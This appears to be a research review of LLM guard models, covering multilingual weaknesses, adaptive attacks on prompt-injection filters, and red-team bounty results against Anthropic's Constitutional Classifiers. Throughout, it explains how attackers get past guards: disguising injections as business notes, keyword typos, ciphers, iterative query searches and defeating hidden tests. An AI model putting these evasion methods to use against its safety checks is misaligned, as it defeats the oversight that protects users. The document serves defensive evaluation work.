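Accuracy also falls when nobody is trying to deceive the guard, for example when prompts are not in English. On Astroware's own multilingual test, its smaller guard flagged 22% of harmless prompts in English, 63% in Southeast Asian languages and 69% in Indic languages. Its miss rates stayed below 9%, so its errors would mostly affect honest users.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in ten African languages, using conversations based on questions from 155 local experts. Each guard had to decide whether a chatbot had broken a policy written for the situation. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 97 in English. This fell to 85 when only the conversation was in an African language, and to 78 when the policy was too. The 120-billion-parameter version fell from 95 to 52. The team used machine translation and discarded poor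 translations, but translation errors may still account for some of the drop.

Better training data seems to close much of the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports a difference of only about one F1 point between English and ten Indic languages for a guard trained on all of them. The gap does not appear in Chinese, where 17 of the 18 current guards that Wu and colleagues tested scored higher than in English on both prompts and responses.

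### Long conversations and unusual formats

Most guard models are trained on short exchanges, and harm that builds up over several messages is harder to detect. *PsychoPass* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 had 24% recall on six-turn adversarial conversations. Recall was 16% without the last turn, which may contain the most revealing text.

Extra material can change a verdict even when it isn't part of an attack. Many products look up documents and add them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding documents reversed input filters' verdicts in 10.9% of cases and output filters' verdicts in 8.4%. Most of these reversals turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

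Encoded text is a more extreme case. In Wu and colleagues' test, PolyGuard's F1 on responses dropped from 84 overall to 30 when the original prompt used a cipher or similar code. Guards for harmful content also transfer poorly to software agents, which act on a user's behalf. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, while blocking about 10% of harmless cases in each test.

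### Policies that differ from the training labels

Giving a guard a written policy should avoid disputes over definitions, but following an unfamiliar policy is difficult. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty, and asked them to list exactly which rules were broken. At the first level, each rule stands alone. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites the whole policy using invented concepts so that a model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

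The larger gpt-oss-safeguard listed exactly the rules broken in 38.6% of cases at the first level, 2.0% at the second and 0.2% at the third. The general model GPT-5.5 did so in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. This measure is strict because a typical conversation breaks about six rules and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Gpt-oss-safeguard could often apply a single rule but could not keep track of the whole policy. Its second-level result rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when the team asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context.

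The accuracy of guards trained to read policies can also depend on the type of policy they trained on. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) report that their four-billion-parameter guard was 89.3% accurate on their own test and 71.8% accurate on DynaBench, an earlier test by other researchers.

### What a pass and a failure can establish

Bassani and Sanchez write that their harmful prompts have only "negative predictive power", meaning that the prompts can expose a weakness in a guard but can't establish that it is robust in general. An adaptive attacker can start with every prompt in a fixed test, so against the same guard, the attacker could succeed on at least the share of requests for which one or more versions got through.

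A static test is therefore an easy way to reject a guard, or to find faults that its developer should fix. Such faults can affect many products at once. A single typing error per keyword got a fifth of the most blatant requests past Llama Guard 3 8B. By February 2025, that model had more than 1.2 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 56% of the total for all guard models.

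## What happens to off-the-shelf guards when attackers adapt?

Attackers who adapt get past most off-the-shelf guards in most of the scenarios researchers have tried. The main evidence is a study of twelve defences by Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Three of the defences add protective instructions to the prompt, and three retrain the target model. The other six act as guards. Four are filters, and two look for prompt injections with a test whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

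The team attacked each defence separately, using whichever of its methods seemed most likely to work. The automated methods all repeat a cycle in which a program proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system and revises the best ones. Against the filters, a language model did the revising. The team's contest for human attackers had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants didn't know whether a challenge had a defence, so they had less information than the paper recommends giving to human attackers. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors.

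### How much the filters stopped

All four filters are designed to detect prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, in which an AI agent handles messages, travel or office work for a user and an injection is meant to make it do something else. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model, and also includes MELON, one of the two hidden tests. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The adaptive search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

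| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack every time, so they would have scored perfectly on a static test, but the adaptive search beat both in most scenarios. PIGuard held up best, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. Prompt Guard barely interfered with ordinary work but stopped very few attacks.

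The filters slowed the attacks. The search needed a median of 13 queries to succeed with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. The true difference is larger, because the medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded. But 46 queries is still a small number for a program running unsupervised.

The choice of target model mattered at least as much as the choice of filter. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and no defence, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Prompt Guard left this rate unchanged, while Model Armor reduced it to 56% and PIGuard to 49%. With the Protect AI detector it was 81%, but the detector probably did not help the attacker. Results vary a good deal between runs of the search, and the detector's figure covers a slightly different set of scenarios, because the team excluded those in which it wrongly flagged the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and deleted it.

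### Injections that read like ordinary business text

Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections weren't obviously harmful and showed no clear sign of overriding the user's instructions. They read like ordinary office notes about procedure. The three open filters are small encoders trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, so they do best on text that looks like a known attack.

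A stricter threshold would catch more of these injections but would also block the text they resemble. Let F(s) be the share of harmless texts that score below s, and suppose that a successful injection scores s*. To block it, the operator must set the threshold at s* or lower, so

false-positive rate ≥ 1 − F(s*)

Blocking an injection that scores the same as the median business email means blocking at least half of all business email. An attacker who can keep revising will look for texts with a low s*, because blocking those also stops the most business email. Operators also have little room to tighten these filters, since three of the four already stop the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks.

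A guard probably needs context, such as the user's request, to tell the two kinds of text apart. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the guard's task as judging a web page together with that request. On the paper's fixed test, the general model GPT-5.4 flagged 92% of the pages with injections, and about 95% of its flags were correct. Prompt Guard 2, the newer version of Meta's filter, flagged 9% of the pages with injections. Context explains only part of this gap, because GPT-5.4 is also a much larger model. An adaptive attacker might also narrow the gap.

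Nasr and colleagues still see a use for filters. They are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of the attacks a product receives. But the team objects to treating filters as protection against a determined attacker, and found that combining several didn't solve the problem.

### Tests that the attacker isn't supposed to know

The two remaining guards check whether the text changes a model's behaviour, rather than trying to recognise an injection by its wording. Data Sentinel gives a separate detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably diverted it, so the system flags the text. Its developers had trained the detector against adaptive injections and reported that it missed almost none.

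MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action can't have come from the user's request, so it probably came from an injection.

Both designs assume that an injection will affect the hidden test in the same way as it affects the real task, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't. When attacking Data Sentinel, a program that learned from its own attempts switched the target model to the attacker's task. The model performed that task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Keeping MELON's design secret did little to protect it, because the search found suitable injections by chance. With Llama 3.3 70B as the target, the search reached its 76% ASR without any information about the design.

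MELON did seem to make attacks harder. In the contest, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode without MELON, and 0.4% succeeded with it. The rate also fell for four of the other five models. These rates depend on who entered each challenge, but the drop is much more consistent than for the Protect AI detector, where the rate rose for four of six models. Participants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON.

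Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted material. An injection can't then change the plan, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. These defences don't depend on recognising an attack, but they suit only tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

### How far the figures reach

The search program received confidence scores from the filters. A real attacker could get these scores from an open filter, which anyone can download and run, but is less likely to get them from Model Armor, where the attacker sees only the detail that Google's service returns.

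The paper also warns against ranking the twelve defences by ASR, because the team used different tasks and attacks for different defences. The rows in the table above share one set of scenarios, which makes them easier to compare, but each comes from a single run of the search. With 80 scenarios, sampling error alone gives PIGuard's 71% a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 80%. PIGuard is probably more resistant than Prompt Guard, but the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence that one guard is more resistant than another.

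None of the four filters is designed to detect harmful requests, as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are, so evidence about such guards has to come from elsewhere. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six systems for detecting prompt injections and jailbreaks, including Azure Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard, and evaded them with up to 100% success. In an October 2026 test reported in *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker with 120 attempts at each harmful request had an ASR of 77.5% against an unguarded Llama 3 8B and between 59% and 63% when Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard or ShieldGemma screened the attacker's prompts. Each guard therefore reduced the attacker's successes by about 19% to 24%.

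Other results look far worse for the guards. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker and gave it up to 60 queries for each request in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It got 99.7% of the requests past Qwen3Guard, after 2.7 queries on average. It got 99.2% past YuFeng-XGuard, one of the most accurate guards on fixed tests, after an average of 3.7 queries.

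Much of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Qi and colleagues report a miss rate, which counts every request for which a disguised prompt passes the guard with its harmful intent intact. Hu's team counts only attacks that also draw a harmful answer from the target model. Both figures indicate that these guards, used off the shelf, are a modest obstacle to a persistent attacker.

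### One attempt compared with fifteen

An attacker who makes many attempts will sometimes succeed by luck, without learning anything. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) distinguish these successes from ones that result from learning. They tested models acting as agents, with no separate guard, but their results are relevant to any defence that an attacker can query repeatedly.

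The test has 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model must keep a password secret, and in another it must judge a scientific paper without trusting forged reviews. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker had the full history of earlier rounds, while the defender started each round without it. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defender. Over 15 rounds they succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8%, and the rate was still rising when the contests ended. The abstract in the ICML listing gives slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.

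This comparison doesn't establish that the attackers learned, because more attempts also mean more chances to succeed by luck. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 14% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵). A second experiment shows that the attackers did learn in three of the scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without this record won none of 36, though they also had 15 attempts each.

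Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful series of attacks and replayed them unchanged. The replays worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 12% of the time against the other two. A static test consists largely of such replays, so a new guard can do well on it simply by being different from the old one.

Results also depend on which model attacks. Together, the three attacking models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, though they had three times as many contests. A defence that resists one attack program may therefore fail against another. Jain and colleagues also note that attacking models sometimes refuse to attack, so people could find weaknesses that these models would miss.

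### Why training on known attacks falls short

Training on attacks did not protect the three target models that Nasr and colleagues examined. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against injections, had a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96%. These are target models, not guards, but the reason they failed also applies to guards trained on attacks.

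Let G(x; θ) be the guard's verdict on text x, where θ stands for the guard's parameters, and let L measure how wrong the verdict is compared with the correct label y. Training on a fixed collection of attacks means choosing θ to minimise

average of L(G(x; θ), y)

over the collection. As training changes θ, the guard's weak points move, but the collection stays the same. The guard can reach a low average error by learning whatever the collected attacks have in common, such as a template or an odd style, and an attacker can then drop that feature.

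Robust training replaces each text with the worst version of it that an attacker could produce against the current guard. If A(x) is the set of disguises that keep the meaning of x, the training minimises

average of max L(G(x′; θ), y), with x′ chosen from A(x)

This kind of training takes a lot of compute because the search for the worst x′ has to start again whenever θ changes. It also targets the weak points that an adaptive attacker would look for. Nasr and colleagues point out that in research on image classifiers, only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the training.

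That last condition is harder to meet with language. For images, researchers usually define A(x) as all pixel changes below a certain size. Nobody can list all the ways to disguise a request, so in practice A(x) is whatever a particular attack program can generate, and the guard may remain weak against everything else.

### Guards trained against a changing attacker

DARWIN-Guard, which Qi and colleagues released in July 2026, puts this idea into practice. It starts as a copy of Qwen3Guard. For each training prompt, the attack program tries a series of disguises and stops when one makes the current guard give the wrong verdict. If none does, it keeps the last disguise. The guard then trains on the disguised and original prompts with equal weight. Meanwhile, the attack program expands its set of strategies, from 50 to 200 in the reported experiments, and learns which sequences of them work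 against the current guard.

The attack program also disguises harmless prompts. Without these examples, a guard could learn to treat any disguise as a sign of harm, much as IBM's Granite Guardian did with odd spelling. Qi and colleagues tested this on a set of harmless requests designed to provoke false alarms. When they removed the disguised harmless prompts from the training data, the share of requests that passed fell from 80% to 59%. When they removed all harmless prompts, it fell to 25%. In both cases the guard caught more harmful prompts, probably because it had become more likely to flag any prompt.

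The study also compares training methods, using the same number of examples and the same attack budget for each. The figures below are average recall over nine public test sets.

| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks for the current guard, 100 fixed strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks for the current guard, 200 fixed strategies | 92.5% |
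| Growing strategies, but no learning from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Full method | 95.0% |

The attacker that produced the fixed set had the same 200 strategies as the attacker in the third row, so the rise from 89.6% to 92.5% comes from generating the attacks during training. The rest of the gain comes from letting the attacker change along with the guard. The guard trained with the full method missed about half as many harmful prompts as the guard trained on the fixed set. This supports the theory, but all nine test sets are static.

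A better test used whole families of attacks that were excluded from training. Their ASR was 54% against an early version of the guard and 26% against the final one. The final figure was 38% when the attacker didn't learn from the current guard, and 49% when its strategies stayed at the original 50. The guard's training therefore carried over to unfamiliar attacks, though about a quarter of them still worked.

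Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation should "try as hard as possible to break the defense and ultimately fail." They want the attacker to know the design, have ample computing power and build the attack around the defence, preferably with skilled people taking part. Qi and colleagues ran all the attacks themselves, without an outside team or human attackers, and the attacker that tested the guard belongs to the same framework that trained it. The results are good evidence for the training method, but they don't show how the finished guard would do against an attacker from outside the framework.

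The same paper gives reason for caution. Two older projects, LSA and MAGIC, had also trained a defender against an improving attacker, although their defenders were target models and not separate guards. When Qi and colleagues ran their own attacker against the released defenders, its ASR was above 92% against every one. Each defender had become robust to the attacker it trained against, but not to a different one. DARWIN-Guard has not yet faced an equivalent test.

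Cao and colleagues use a similar cycle to train WARD, their guard for agents that browse the web. WARD reads both the page's code and a screenshot, since an injection may appear in only one of them. The training attacker keeps a record of its successes and failures and can read the guard's written reasoning, so it has more information than an outsider would. A third model, the validator, discards candidates that are no longer genuine attacks. Without this check, the attacker could get credit for harmless text that the guard was right to pass, and the guard would then learn to flag harmless pages.

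WARD's training also addresses a weakness that small encoders don't have. A guard that follows instructions can itself be prompt-injected, because it reads the same page as the agent. Cao and colleagues added 10,500 examples with instructions aimed at the guard, and the same number of harmless ones. They report that WARD stays robust to adaptive attacks, including on kinds of website left out of its training, though here again the developers supplied the attacker.

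### A guard that grades on a scale of 0 to 100

Some researchers hope to resist adaptive attacks without any training. SelfGrader, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, introduced in April 2026, asks an ordinary language model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 100. It doesn't use the grade that the model would write. It looks at the probability the model gives to each possible grade and takes the average:

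m = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 100·p(100)

It then asks how harmless the prompt is and computes a second average, b, in the same way. The final score is

s = ½m + ½(100 − b)

and the guard blocks the prompt if s is above 50. The full version also drops the least likely grades before averaging. Graded examples in the instructions tell the model what the numbers mean. They matter a great deal, because without them the share of attacks that got past the guard rose from 2.5% to 70%. The second question mainly protects honest users. Without it, the false-positive rate rose from 1.9% to 29%.

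In the main tests, Llama 3 8B was both the target model and the guard. With SelfGrader, the overall attack success rate was 0.11%, but this is a weak measure of the guard because the same attacks succeeded only 10% of the time without one. The share of attack prompts that passed the guard is more informative. It averaged 2.5% over six known kinds of attack and was highest, at 12%, for harmful requests in various languages.

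For the adaptive tests, the team ran existing attack programs with a limited number of rounds. One searched randomly for additions to the prompt that would make a guard classify it as allowed. It got 0% of prompts past SelfGrader, 47% past Llama Guard, and 29% past SelfDefend, another guard that uses a general model. SelfGrader also did well against programs that revised their prompts using feedback from both the target model and the guard.

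This goes further than a static test but falls short of the twelve-defence standard. Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that reuse general attack programs without redesigning them for the defence. A search that pushes a guard towards one particular answer may work poorly against a guard that averages over 101 grades, so the result of zero could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong guard. An attacker who could see SelfGrader's finely graded score would learn from every attempt whether a change had helped, and one with the model's weights could calculate which changes would help most.

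The paper includes a theorem that bounds how far the score can stray from the correct grade. The bound is the sum of several errors, including the language model's error in applying the grading scale, multiplied by 100. An adaptive attacker looks for prompts that make this error large. The theorem also covers only prompts for which its assumptions hold, so it offers no guarantee against a prompt designed to break them.

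### A guard that looks up past attacks

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a guard that updates a library and leaves its models unchanged. The library holds known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies from research papers, and harmful responses. The input filter compares a new prompt with the stored prompts and then with the strategies. The output filter compares the target model's response with the stored responses. The system regularly searches the internet for new material. If the output filter catches an attack that the input filter missed, the system adds the prompt to the library.

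GuardrailAgent caught between 93% and 94% of attacks on three older models that the team chose for their weak safeguards, compared with 69% to 73% for Llama Guard 4. It also flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. When GuardrailAgent started with an empty library and used only its own feedback, it went from catching 3% of attacks to 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

The averages conceal how much GuardrailAgent's detection rate varied by type of attack. It caught every attack built on certain well-known templates, because such attacks closely resemble one another, but only 70% to 77% of the attacks from PAIR, a program that revises each prompt in response to the target model's answers. PAIR's attacks are the most like an adaptive attacker's, and they vary too much for a library of examples to cover. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a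 competing guard, similarly argues that guards relying on stored attacks must first encounter an attack, and then generalise poorly to its variants.

Chang and colleagues say they assume a powerful, unconstrained attacker, but they tested GuardrailAgent against much milder adaptive attacks. They added standard injection phrases to existing jailbreaks, and used a small language model to swap in synonyms so that the prompts looked less like the stored ones. Neither test reliably defeated the input filter. The synonyms helped prompts evade the filter's first comparison, but the second caught enough of them that overall detection went up. The team did not search for prompts that pass both comparisons, either by hand or with a program. Of the new defences, GuardrailAgent has the weakest evidence of resistance to adaptive attack.

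The feedback process also misses attacks, because it learns only from those the output filter catches. Chang and colleagues separately tested jailbreaks that had drawn unsafe answers from one of the target models. The input filter missed 13.7% of them, and the output filter caught 15.9% of those misses. About five in six of the attacks that got past the input filter therefore never reached the library, and an attacker who found one could keep using it until it appeared in a public source.

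## How have Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers held against red teams?

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have held up far longer against attackers than off-the-shelf guards, but skilled attackers have still found universal jailbreaks for several versions. Nasr and colleagues' search program typically needed fewer than 50 queries when it beat a prompt-injection filter, while Anthropic's paid red-teamers made roughly 50,000 to 200,000 queries for each serious success, depending on the version. The two figures come from different tasks, and Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrower range of content than most guards. The tested versions screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so their developers could concentrate the training on a few subjects.

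### From written rules to a trained guard

Constitutional Classifiers are named after the "constitution" behind each guard, a plain-language list of what to block and what to pass. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons in which the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry and naming common medicines. A guard trained only on the forbidden list could easily learn to flag chemistry in general.

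Anthropic turns these lists into training examples with a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The model writes prompts in every category, then harmful and harmless responses to them. Anthropic then makes more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Anthropic adds harmless prompts from contractors to train the guard on ordinary requests.

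The company then fine-tunes a language model on the labelled examples, which means training it further until it predicts the labels well. The researchers had first tried giving a general model written instructions, but they preferred fine-tuning because it let them correct particular weaknesses and a specialised model can do the job with less computation.

The output filter has to decide whether to stop a response before it has seen the rest. After each token, it estimates the probability that the full response will turn out to be harmful. Let y be 1 if the full response is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let p(t) be the estimate after t tokens. For a response of T tokens, the training minimises

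λ · L_text + the sum over t = 1, …, T of [−y ln p(t) − (1 − y) ln(1 − p(t))]

The sum penalises the filter at every token for a confident wrong estimate. L_text measures how badly the model predicts the text, and λ sets its weight. This term stops the model from drifting too far from its original language ability.

At the start of training, p(t) is simply the filter's score s(t) for that token. The training gradually replaces it with the highest score so far:

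p(t) = (1 − ω) · s(t) + ω · max(s(1), …, s(t))

where ω rises from 0 to 1. The highest score matters because the system can't take back a decision to stop. If three successive tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the response ends at the second token and the low third score comes too late. Sharma and colleagues don't use the highest score from the start because only one token in each response would then teach the filter anything, which can make training unstable.

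Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and generating new training examples. In the researchers' tests, larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of altering the examples generally improved detection at a fixed false-positive rate. But the classifier learns from attacks that a person or a model has already thought of, so measuring its resistance to new ones requires real attackers.

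### The first bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that guarded the same model. Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs red-teaming programmes, to invite 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated. They received ten harmful questions and a description of the system's design, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

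No participant got answers to all ten questions. Participants submitted 113 reports, and nine succeeded on more than six questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports combined. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, so Anthropic still paid $95,000.

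The prototype was too strict for a real product, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Participants also had little reason to improve an attack once its answers reached half the required detail, so stronger attacks may have existed. But some of the best reports probably overstate what attackers gained, because many high-scoring answers were very long and rambling, or answered a more innocent version of the question. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had found it easier to beat the grading than the classifiers.

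One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software fault that sometimes let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged a response. The researchers excluded the report because the classifier had worked correctly. That is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but a real attacker would still have received the text. Cunningham and colleagues later found that such faults can amount to effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

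The researchers also ran a random sample of the programme participants' queries against several versions of the system to measure what each layer contributed.

| System | Share of queries that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with trained refusals | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and input filter | 2% |
| Trained refusals, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

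Most of the protection came from the guards, and the model's own refusals stopped few of these attacks. The helpful-only model, which never refuses, still had a low rate because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the guards, so the questions were no longer harmful to answer.

Sharma and colleagues also considered how much partial success would help someone carry out a long technical process. The best participant got detailed answers to 60% of the questions. If an attacker had the same chance at each of N steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them would be 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. The researchers offer this model only as an illustration, because it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. The actual questions varied widely in difficulty, with only four reports succeeding on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest.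 Under the same model, an attack that works 95% of the time at each step would get through all ten about 60% of the time, which is why universal jailbreaks matter so much.

### The public challenge

Sharma and colleagues also built a less strict version. On a static test of jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. To test the method against live attackers, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each requiring participants to get a detailed answer to one question about chemical weapons.

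Anthropic reports that 339 people took part in the challenge, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. All 339 passed the first level, and four passed the eighth and last. Participants therefore got single answers fairly often but rarely a full set. The four successes came on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

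Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and then update them. Both points are fair, but real attackers have no seven-day deadline and won't report a successful jailbreak to the company.

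### Why separate filters left gaps

Some of the most damaging attacks came from testers with much better access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave early versions of its classifiers to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their testers could see the classifiers' scores, read internal design documents and practise on models without safeguards. They found several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of these, but one jailbreak led it to redesign the safeguards because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks.

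*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of the problem to judging prompts and responses separately. The input filter judges a prompt before the target model has interpreted it, but a harmful request scattered through a long, otherwise innocent text may become recognisable only when the model begins to answer. The output filter can't see the prompt, so it may not recognise a response in which harmless words stand for dangerous ones.

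Probability makes the output filter's difficulty clearer. Given only a response w, the best it can do is average over all the prompts u that might have produced w:

P(harmful | w) = the sum over u of P(u | w) · P(harmful | u, w)

Suppose a response reads like ordinary advice, and only one in 10,000 such responses hides something harmful. A well-calibrated output filter would score it 0.0001 and let it pass. But given the actual prompt, the probability of harm might be close to 1. An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the response together, so it estimates this second probability, P(harmful | u, w).

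Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, then checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation as the target model writes. It needed no special training because the team found that its existing input classifier also worked well on complete exchanges. The classifier may still miss a disguised request that the target model can understand, because the target model is often larger and more capable.

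Disguises also reduce accuracy less in more capable target models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6.

### Red-team results for four systems

Anthropic's later bounty programmes tested both designs. According to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic invited red-teamers in May 2025 to attack updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for rewards of up to $25,000, then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published results for four systems in a paper that later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

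Their main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that works on more than five of the eight target questions. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the reported counts.

| System | Target model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
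| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system, with an activation probe and an exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of discoveries is m, the chance of seeing exactly k is

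e^(−m) · mᵏ / k!

The lower limit is the expected number of discoveries, m, at which seeing k (the observed number) or more would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the m at which seeing k or fewer would. For the oldest system's 13 discoveries, the limits are 6.9 and 22.2, which over 695 thousand queries gives 0.010 to 0.032 discoveries per thousand. For the production system's one discovery, they are 0.025 and 5.57, which over 198 thousand queries gives 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. Any true rate between 0.010 and 0.028 per thousand is therefore compatible with both systems' results. If red-teamers kept finding vulnerabilities in the production system at the same rate, they would need about 1.6 million queries, eight times as many as they made, before its interval lay entirely below the oldest system's.

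The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat stronger. The three systems that use them had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a combined rate of 0.008 per thousand. If their true rate were the same as the separate filters' rate, a difference at least this favourable would occur about 4% of the time. By contrast, Anthropic reports that the single exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half, but this is based on only two discoveries, and a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about 25% of the time.

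Even the combined comparison isn't a clean experiment. One person's queries aren't independent of each other, and the target models differed. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference in models mattered little because the classifiers account for most of a system's resistance, and the results from the first bounty programme support this. A more serious problem is that the exchange classifier used a larger model to read responses than the output filter did, so some of its advantage may come from that model's size rather than from seeing the prompt.

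Anthropic introduced new questions and rewards before testing the last two systems, which may also have raised or lowered the count of high-risk vulnerabilities. It paid extra for more detailed answers and gave participants the old questions to practise on, along with their grading rubrics. These changes should have helped participants find universal jailbreaks. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting an attack that worked on only six.

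The time red-teamers needed to find vulnerabilities is inconclusive. They reported an average of 33 hours per high-risk vulnerability in the cascade and 30 hours for the only one in the production system, though the latter was the longest time to a first discovery for any of the four systems. These times are participants' own estimates, and the vulnerability counts are very small.

### Universal jailbreaks and outside experts

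Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of target questions in a domain. Six of eight is a majority, so this definition could include every high-risk vulnerability. But they count a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeds on all eight questions. The claim that nobody found one for the production system depends on this stricter standard.

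By that standard, red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for the separate filters, after an average of 27 hours, and one for the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the production system, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. For the cascade, the researchers report that no attack got answers to all eight questions with about the same detail as an unguarded model. This claim is weaker because it would still be true if an attack got half the detail on every question.

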